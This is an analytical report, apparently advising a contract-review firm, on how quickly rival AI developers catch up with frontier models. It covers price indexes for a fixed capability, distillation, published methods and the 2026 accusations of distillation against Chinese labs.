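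A firm with a new capability mainly wants a forecast of how long its lead will last, and a lag measured backwards doesn't provide one. scaling01 forecast when a Chinese model would match the 161 points scored on the ECI by Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The general trend for Chinese models gave 11 months, and Moonshot's faster trend gave 8.6. Both are much longer than the five months by which Kimi K3 trailed on the same index. The forecasts may be too long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, a stronger model than Mythos Preview, on the Progress Index after about seven months. But Kimi K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI, and the same may be true of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

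### Why the gap can narrow and widen at once

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, argue that part of this dispute is about the choice of measure. They compare a frontier developer, which spends more on computing every year, with a developer on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and better training methods, so the effective computing power of both grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster. If it multiplies by *b* each year for the frontier developer and by a smaller number *a* for the other, and both start from *C*, then the gap on a performance measure *P* after *t* years is

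P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C)

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero in the long run if the measure has a ceiling, such as 100% on a benchmark, because the frontier developer nears the ceiling first and then has little room left to improve. If there is no ceiling, the gap closes only when performance grows extremely slowly with computing power, more slowly than the logarithm of its logarithm. Otherwise the gap persists and may keep growing.

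The same two models can show both patterns. Suppose that a task consists of many steps and that one mistake ruins it. If the chance of a mistake at each step is *e*, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of

n = log(0.5) / log(1 − e)

steps. In this invented example, the stronger model improves faster than the weaker one:

| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
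| Steps it gets right, today | 99.9% | 99% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task at even odds, today | 693 steps | 69 steps | 624 steps |
| Steps it gets right, later | 99.999% | 99.9% | 0.1 points |
| Longest task at even odds, later | 69,314 steps | 693 steps | 68,621 steps |

The weaker model has almost caught up in accuracy but is further behind than ever in the length of task it can handle. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would judge these models differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right, so she soon stops noticing the difference between the models. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will keep paying for the stronger model.

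The theorem is about the long run, and according to the paper, a gap on a measure with a ceiling usually widens before it narrows. The model also assumes that improvements in chips and algorithms reach everyone, but a developer that keeps its best methods secret would slow the others down.

In this model, the lag in months keeps growing, even on a benchmark where the scores are converging. If the frontier developer's effective computing power grows ninefold a year and the other developer's grows threefold, the second developer needs two years to reach what the first reached in one, and four years to reach what the first reached in two. Actual open-weight lags have not grown like this, probably because the leading open-weight developers do not have fixed budgets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about three times as much computation to train V4-Pro in 2026 as it had used for V3 in 2024.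 Open-weight developers can also learn from the frontier models themselves, which makes catching up cheaper than leading.

How long customers will pay for a lead in AI capability depends on the task. Contract review probably has a ceiling, because a model can't do better than finding every risky clause, so a lead in it will be temporary. A lead in long, unsupervised work could last much longer. Where a buyer awards a whole contract to the best-performing model, the frontier developer can keep winning even after its lead in scores has become tiny.

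## How fast the price of a given capability falls

A firm such as Marlow needs to know how soon a second supplier will have its capability and what that supplier will charge. The price of the newest models is a poor guide to that charge. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares price lists in which OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50 in July 2026. The later price is only a sixth lower, but Fable 5 can do far more than o1-preview, and a customer who needs only what o1-preview could do has much cheaper options.

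Researchers therefore hold capability fixed and track what it costs. One method picks a score on a benchmark and finds the cheapest model that reached it at each date. Another, the hedonic index, uses every model on sale and estimates

log(price) = a + b × capability + d(t)

The coefficient b is how steeply prices rise with capability, and d(t) is a separate number for each month t. If d drops by 0.5, a model of the same capability costs about 61% (e^−0.5) of what it did before.

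A simpler method, the matched-model index, follows the price of each existing model from month to month and ignores a new model until its second month on sale. According to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software this way in its consumer price index. The method misses any gain from a better model going on sale at the old one's price.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

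Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running models on three tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software). For each model, they multiplied the tokens it used on the test by the lowest price any provider charged. They took the prices from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast cost fell at a given score.

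| Test | Yearly fall, all models | Yearly fall, open-weight models | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Software bugs | 4.7-fold | too few models | too few models |

Competition between hosting companies should keep the price of using an open-weight model close to the cost of the chips that run it. When that price falls, the cause is therefore mostly technical progress rather than a developer giving up profit.

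These estimates are rough. The 90% interval for the science test runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and the one for software bugs includes a price rise. The results also depend on excluding the poor-value models. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval again includes a rise. A buyer who always moves to the best-value model gets a fall of five to ten times a year. Marlow would get less if it stayed with one supplier.

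In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of a given capability fell 13-fold a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. At the early rate, a task that costs $10 when it first becomes possible costs a little over $1 six months later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, most of the premium is gone within about two quarters, roughly when the first open-weight models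 catch up.

Earlier estimates were much higher. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But it compared prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, which Gundlach and colleagues give as one reason their figures are lower.

### Three price indexes from one marketplace

Zhang and colleagues built three price indexes from OpenRouter's data for February 2024 to October 2026. Their hedonic index, which holds capability, speed and some other features fixed, fell 71% a year. The average price buyers paid per token fell only 17%. The prices of versions already on sale fell 14% a year when every version counts equally, but rose about 11% when heavily used versions count for more. Developers changed a list price in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a version was on sale.

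All three can be true at once. Suppose that every buyer uses model A, at $4 per million tokens. A year later, A still costs $4. A new model B is just as good and costs $1.16, while a much better model C costs $5. A's own price has not moved, but the price of A's capability has fallen 71%. If 10% of tokens now go to A, 40% to B and 50% to C, the average price is

0.1 × $4 + 0.4 × $1.16 + 0.5 × $5 = $3.36

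which is 16% lower than before. Half the market has used the progress to buy a better model, so average prices have hardly moved.

Developers generally let customers leave an old version rather than cut its price, so Marlow's bill will rarely fall unless it tests a new model and switches to it.

At the hedonic rate, a task that costs $10 today will cost $10 × 0.29 = $2.90 in a year and $2.90 × 0.29 = $0.84 in two years. This assumes the newer model needs as many tokens as the old one.

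### A slower estimate

Zhu used the same kind of index on a larger set of models, with 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers, and found a much slower decline. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval, 10% to 59%). At that rate, the $10 task would cost $6.00 after one year and $3.60 after two. Prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, so Zhu, like Zhang and colleagues, attributes almost all of the decline to new models.

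Part of the gap between 40% and 71% is probably due to weighting. Zhu counts every listing equally, whereas Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models that people use most. When Zhu weighted 56 models by their use on OpenRouter in 2025, the estimated annual price fall for those models rose from 86% to 95%. The periods differ too, since the OpenRouter data include most of 2024.

The capability score is another source of doubt. Zhu linked older and newer models through ten benchmarks, six of which showed signs that later models had seen the questions in training. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one of Zhu's three methods it lowered the estimated annual price decline from 53% to 30%. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

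Prices also fell unevenly, which a yearly rate doesn't show. Half of the total decline Zhu found came in February and September 2025, when important new models entered the data. There was no clear fall between January and July 2026.

DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the February drop. It cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1-preview, the model it had caught up with, cost about 27 times as much, at $15 and $60. As Taboga points out, the weights were public, so the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge.

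### Why token prices mislead

Kimi K3 was also an open-weight model close to the frontier, but Moonshot priced it like a frontier product. Taboga puts its price per token at less than a third of Fable 5's, which makes it look cheap. The last column below gives the cost of running every test in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index once.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full test suite |
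|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's price per token was 30% of Fable 5's, but it cost 43% as much to run. It wrote about 130 million output tokens in the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens cost $1,950, or four fifths of its total cost. Sometimes a model with a higher price per token costs less to run. Grok 4.5's output tokens were priced 36% higher than GLM-5.2's, but it was 10% cheaper over the whole suite.

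Even the cost of a test suite leaves out some of what a customer pays for, such as speed. Kimi K3 was the slowest of the six, at 33 tokens a second compared with 177 for GLM-5.2. Mira, a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that finished work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that the price of all this probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Marlow may already pay more for a lawyer to check a flagged clause than for the tokens.

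Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task and could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in Epoch AI's research, so the 13-fold figure can't be confirmed or refuted from this data.

### Why total spending can still rise

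If the price of a capability falls 71% in a year, spending on it stays the same only if people use about 3.4 times as much. Use of AI models has often grown faster than that. OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion in October 2026, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that the marketplace's revenue typically grew about twelvefold in the year after a frontier model's launch. Some of this growth came from customers moving to OpenRouter from elsewhere, so the market as a whole has grown more slowly.

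Buyers also move up to harder tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the then-current frontier model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. On the science questions, about half the improvement in scores over time was associated with higher spending per test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

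The researcher Toby Ord expects the burden of inference costs to last. He argues that training by trial and reward mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, and someone has to pay for the extra tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument and replies that the cost of reaching any particular capability falls fast. Both can be right, because the contract check that Marlow sells today gets cheaper, while a new product in which an agent compares each contract with ten years of earlier ones may cost more than the old product ever did.

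Taboga reports that use of both open-weight and closed models grew in the eighteen months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and that demand for AI chips did not decline. Cheap reasoning seems to have added customers and uses faster than it lowered the cost of each.

### What makes the price fall

Better hardware explains a fairly small part of the decline. Gundlach and colleagues assume that chips make a given amount of computation 30% cheaper each year, and removing that effect reduces the decline in their table from 4.6-fold to 3.2-fold. The source they cite gives a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost and would leave a decline of about 3.5-fold. Newer chips may bring larger gains for agents. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity.

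Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining threefold fall to algorithms. They did not measure it directly, so it includes anything their hardware figure misses. One important technique is the mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) credits this and two other techniques with helping DeepSeek train V3, the model on which R1 builds, with a tenth of the computation of the next best open model.

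Smaller models are an important part of the price decline, but their effect overlaps with that of better algorithms, because developers need better training methods or distillation to make a small model as good as an old large one. Zhu estimates that GPT-5 nano accounted for 43% of the September 2025 drop in the index and GPT-5 mini for another 21%. Both came from OpenAI, so a leading developer was undercutting its own larger models, as with GPT-4.1 mini on contract clauses.

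The effect of competition is harder to measure. If open-weight prices follow technical costs, any faster fall across all models should reflect shrinking profit margins. Based on the first table, that extra fall was about 1.15-fold a year on science questions and 2.5-fold on mathematics. The intervals are so wide that these estimates show little more than that competition probably helped lower prices. Gundlach and colleagues also found a sudden price drop among closed models in the middle range of science scores, but not among open ones.

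*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes the fall to price wars and to companies with spare capacity selling below cost to win customers, but it gives no measurements. Nils Lehr similarly objected, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the price fall may be a subsidy. No public data show how large that part is. Some prices have already gone back up. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised that of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after a low launch price had attracted many users. Marlow could protect itself against such increases by checking that its product also works with an open-weight model that several companies host.

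## How rivals reproduce a frontier capability

To match a frontier model, a developer has to know that the capability is possible, know roughly how to build it, and have enough computing power to train its own model. It can learn from the leader's announcements, published research, the leader's former employees, open weights, and the answers the leader's model gives, but none of these supplies the computing power.

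### Proof that it can be done

Before anyone has shown a capability, a research director must choose among many approaches that may all fail. Once a rival announces the capability, she knows that at least one approach works and can move most of her team onto it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that several athletes broke soon after the first did.

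AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, is an unusually clear example. DeepMind showed its results at the CASP14 prediction contest in late 2020 but did not publish the method until 15 July 2021. In between, outsiders knew that the program went directly from the sequences of related proteins to a structure, and that it used attention, a technique that lets a network weigh how much each part of its input matters to the others. They did not know the exact architecture, what the training rewarded, or the tricks that made it work.

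A small team of academics published RoseTTAFold, its own version of AlphaFold 2, on the same day as DeepMind's paper, about seven months after the contest. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it on 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates at about half the computation that AlphaFold 2 needed. A demonstration and an outline of the method were therefore enough for the team to reproduce most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The ten-point gap was probably due to details DeepMind had not yet published, though the smaller training run may also have contributed.

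### Published methods: from o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. It disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and that scores rose when the model reasoned for longer. It did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, on 20 January 2025. Taboga describes R1 as roughly equal to o1 on mathematics and science, although it took longer to catch up on other measures.

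Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how they did it. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward for reaching the right answer in the required format, and the training compared it with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

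If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The normalized scores are then +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the text of right attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely, without anyone showing the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it learned to check its own work.

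The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the team added a few thousand readable examples, followed by more reinforcement learning. It then added about 800,000 training examples and a last round of reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of those examples were reasoning problems, for which the team kept only correct solutions.

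DeepSeek built partly on earlier publications. Its training algorithm simplifies one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and saves memory by dropping a second model that estimates how well each attempt is going. DeepSeek then published the full method, making it available to everyone, including its larger rivals.

According to Taboga, DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on reinforcement learning and about $5.6 million on the base model. DeepSeek supplied most of these figures itself, and later analysts doubted them. The figures also exclude earlier research and failed experiments, which the next firm can skip by using a published method.

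The recipe works best where a computer can check the answer. Guo and colleagues could not build a reliable reward for writing, so they relied on human-labelled examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. They also used little reinforcement learning for software engineering, because the tests took so long to run, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. A rival copying Marlow would be somewhere in between, because a program can compare a model's flags with a lawyer's, but a lawyer has to mark the contracts first.

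R1 may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues say that they trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add AI-generated text. But they also found that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which shows that a developer can train on some of the leader's outputs without intending to.

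### Staff who change employer

Employees who move to a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Employees also share this knowledge without changing jobs. Lambert (2026) writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff go home and discuss their models' latest technical secrets with friends. According to Lambert, Chinese labs share ideas more deliberately and build on each other's work.

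Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning technique behind o1 within about two weeks of the model's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably already developed most of it.

Movement of researchers between companies may help the leaders as much as the followers. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but others move the other way, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

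Developers also need to test a new employee's knowledge on their own models. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could learn everything they needed from leaks, they could skip most of those experiments.

### Released weights

Anyone who downloads a good open-weight model gets its full capability without needing to understand how the developer built it, and can start improving it immediately. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* describes how outsiders quickly compressed Z.ai's GLM-5 after its February 2026 release and published a version that runs offline. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told the magazine that much of the progress now comes from improving a finished model, which takes far less time than training one from scratch.

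Rivals can use only the weights that developers choose to release. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, and that Meta, once the most vocal advocate of open weights, has wavered. Licences can also add conditions. Meta's Llama 3 licence requires companies with more than 700 million users to ask for permission. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

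A firm that downloads a model only matches everyone else who downloaded the same one. To go further, it has to improve the model, often by distillation.

### How distillation works

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Suppose a contract clause begins "This agreement renews", and a strong model, the teacher, gives 70% to "automatically", 20% to "annually" and 10% to "only". In the strict sense of distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from all three numbers. Training adjusts the student to reduce

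loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for each token x and q(x) is the student's. A student that gives 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.89. The loss falls to its minimum, 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training on text that the teacher model has written. The student then gets only the word the teacher chose at each point, and it needs many examples to learn how often the teacher would have chosen another. Outsiders usually have to work this way with a closed model, because its developer seldom reveals the full probabilities. With an open-weight teacher, they can calculate the probabilities themselves.

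DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, using about 4 billion tokens of examples by Epoch AI's count. DeepSeek had trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many. The table gives scores on AIME, MATH (a set of competition problems) and the science questions in GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
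| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so the 32B version needs nearly as much computation per token as R1 but about a twentieth of the memory.

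Even the smallest version scores only 13 points below R1 on MATH, but it scores 51 points below R1 on AIME, which is harder. Its GPQA score is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A seller who quoted only the MATH scores could make the small models look almost as good as R1.

Small models can also store fewer facts, which probably explains part of the drop on GPQA. OpenAI's "mini" models are often worse at recalling knowledge too. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep its broad range of abilities.

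### Why imitation weakens on long tasks

A student that learns from examples sees the situations that its teacher got into. If it does something its teacher would not have done, it may end up in a situation that none of the examples cover. Let *e* be the chance of such a departure at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − e)^T

If a student model copies its teacher correctly 99% of the time (e = 0.01), its chance of making at least one error is 9.6% in a 10-step task and 63% in a 100-step task. It could look excellent at answering questions about a contract and still make a mistake in most negotiations that take a hundred searches, edits and emails.

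Errors grow faster with task length if one mistake leads to others. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then about 0.5 in the 10-step task and 37 in the 100-step task, or about seventy times as many.

This is a worst case, and real models often do better. Some departures are harmless, since two lawyers can reach the same deal by different routes, and a good student may notice and correct a mistake. More accurate copying also helps. With e = 0.001, the chance of a departure in 100 steps falls to 9.5%.

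Reinforcement learning deals with the problem more directly, because the model practises in the situations its own mistakes create. Lambert argues that distillation matters less because the last stage of training is now mostly about a model "undergoing experience". Epoch AI similarly expects followers to need their own practice environments and large-scale reinforcement learning, no matter how many of the leader's answers they collect.

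### How much distillation still helps

Distillation can still save a follower a lot of work. Olmo 3, an open model from the American research institute Ai2, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. However, the gap is wider on some other tests, and OpenAI, unlike a rival, had full access to the teacher model.

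Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computation needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more for a narrow skill. The evidence is thin. The savings are measured in tokens in one case and parameters in the other, and neither converts neatly into computation.

A frontier model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice tasks and by grading a student model's attempts where no simple program can. Neither use requires the student to copy the teacher's steps, so long tasks are less of an obstacle. This may be why distillation has stayed useful as training has moved towards agents.

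### The February 2026 accusation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions to train their models on Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges. The last column below estimates the tokens involved by assuming 10,000 per exchange, a rough guess that Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

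| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | 130 billion |

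On this estimate, MiniMax collected more than thirty times as many tokens as DeepSeek used to distil R1, while DeepSeek collected less than half as many as it used for R1. Lambert thinks a quantity like MiniMax's could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. For DeepSeek, Claude's answers look more like a supplement, unless it used them mainly for grading.

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says that when it launched a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. If so, a follower can start learning from a frontier model within a day of its release.

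OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to the House committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (quoted in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*).

None of the three Chinese companies immediately answered requests for comment, Babu reported in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. Later denials concerned a different accusation, that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied this on 21 July and credited the model's performance to new architecture, according to 李 (2026) in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Dean Ball, a critic at OpenAI, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

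China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the K3 accusation as baseless and a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled from Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Researchers interviewed for Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also pointed to a lack of evidence.

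The February accusation is more specific, since Anthropic gives counts for each company and says it traced the requests through technical records. But those records are private, and Anthropic has a commercial interest. It also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which would slow the same competitors. At most, outsiders can conclude that large-scale collection probably happened. How much it improved the resulting models is unknown, and Taboga treats the effectiveness of distillation as an open question.

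The practice seems to have continued. In September 2026, WDEZ reported that Anthropic had disrupted such attempts by seven China-based labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and had linked the largest attempt to Alibaba.

### Defences and what they cost

A developer can hide its model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. This deprives rivals of the most useful training material, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers. But it makes the product worse for customers who want to check the work, such as a lawyer who wants to know why Marlow's software flagged a clause. The protection is also incomplete, since Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

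Restricting who can use a model gives stronger protection, because rivals cannot distil from answers they never see. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release in the spring of 2026. A developer that does this gives up revenue from the customers it excludes, and rivals can still reach the same capability another way. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely five months earlier.

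Contract terms cost little to write, and Marlow could use them to forbid competitors to train on its product's outputs, as developers such as Anthropic already do. If a rival bought a subscription, uploaded 10,000 contracts and trained a model on the flags, Marlow would have a claim against it. The claim would be hard to prove, because the rival's model would contain no recognisable copy of anything Marlow owns.

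Anthropic has also built systems that look for distillation in its traffic, and it shares what it finds with other labs. It has tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, which makes it harder for some honest customers to sign up. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That will be hard, because the clear, correct explanations customers want are also useful for training.

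The law so far offers limited help against distillation. According to 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese commentary on American policy, prosecutors struggle to reach people overseas under the main US computer-crime statute, and a company suing over trade secrets would have to show that particular outputs gave its rival a particular capability. The commentary reports that by July 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would punish foreign offenders through export controls and sanctions. A White House memorandum had also classed foreign distillation campaigns as a national security threat. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the federal government to pass it.

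Tougher rules would also have drawbacks. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has threatened countermeasures against American restrictions. China's Ministry of Commerce points out that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. A badly drafted law could also cover the ordinary distillation that developers use to make their own models cheaper.

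The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If so, enforcement against such copying would be very valuable. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, argues instead that distillation helps Chinese labs but is "not a panacea", and that regulating it would not decide who leads. Longpre doubts that anyone can prevent distillation entirely. The committee may be right about the scale of the copying but overestimate what stopping it would achieve, because a lab that loses access to Claude would still have published methods, open weights and its own researchers.

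### Why computing power still limits followers

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In considering whether any of the routes could make up for that gap, Epoch AI points out that a technique narrows it only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A new algorithm that halves the cost of training for everyone would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

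Published methods and job moves mostly don't narrow the gap, because the leaders read the same papers and hire from the same pool. Distillation helps followers more, since they can learn from a stronger model while the leader has only its own models to learn from. If distillation let a follower reach a given capability with a quarter of the computation, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, but the follower would still be behind.

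Copying also takes time. If a follower understood a new method on the day of its release but needed three months to train a model with it, the leader would spend those three months on its next model.

DeepSeek-R1 is a difficult case for this argument. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. By those estimates, DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI on some tests with a tenth of the computation. But reasoning was an unusually large step forward, and it was so new that nobody had yet spent much computing power on it. OpenAI had the same method and could use more computing power on it.

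Lambert finds it surprising that the gap has not grown, given how much more the leading American labs spend. Epoch AI attributes this to followers' computing power roughly keeping pace with the leaders'. On that view, the gap could widen over the next two or three years, as American companies build much larger data centres while export controls hold back Chinese ones. Chinese labs could reduce this disadvantage by renting computing power abroad. Epoch AI is less sure about the longer run.

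Followers need computing power to run their models as well as to train them. Moonshot reproduced most of a frontier capability with Kimi K3, but within days of the release it had so many requests that it stopped accepting new subscribers for a while.

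## How general-purpose tools absorb specialised AI products

Marlow competes with other contract-review firms and with the developer whose model it rents. A general-purpose tool usually absorbs a specialised product in two steps. First, a general model becomes as good at the task as the product built for it. Then a company adds the task to a product that the same customers already pay for.

### General models overtake specialised ones

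In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which had no special training in finance.

*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT and GPT-4 with Bloomberg's model on public tests, using Bloomberg's published scores for its own model. The last column of the table gives the score of the best small model trained specifically for each test. All scores are out of 100.

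| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 86 | 51 | 84 |
| Judging the tone towards a particular company or topic | 88 | 75 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a chain of questions about a company's figures | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, so Bloomberg's model was already behind on most of them when it was released. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may be the reason.

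The small models did much better than BloombergGPT and easily beat GPT-4 on two tasks. But their performance depended heavily on their training data. The best model for finding names scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements and only 17 after training on general text.

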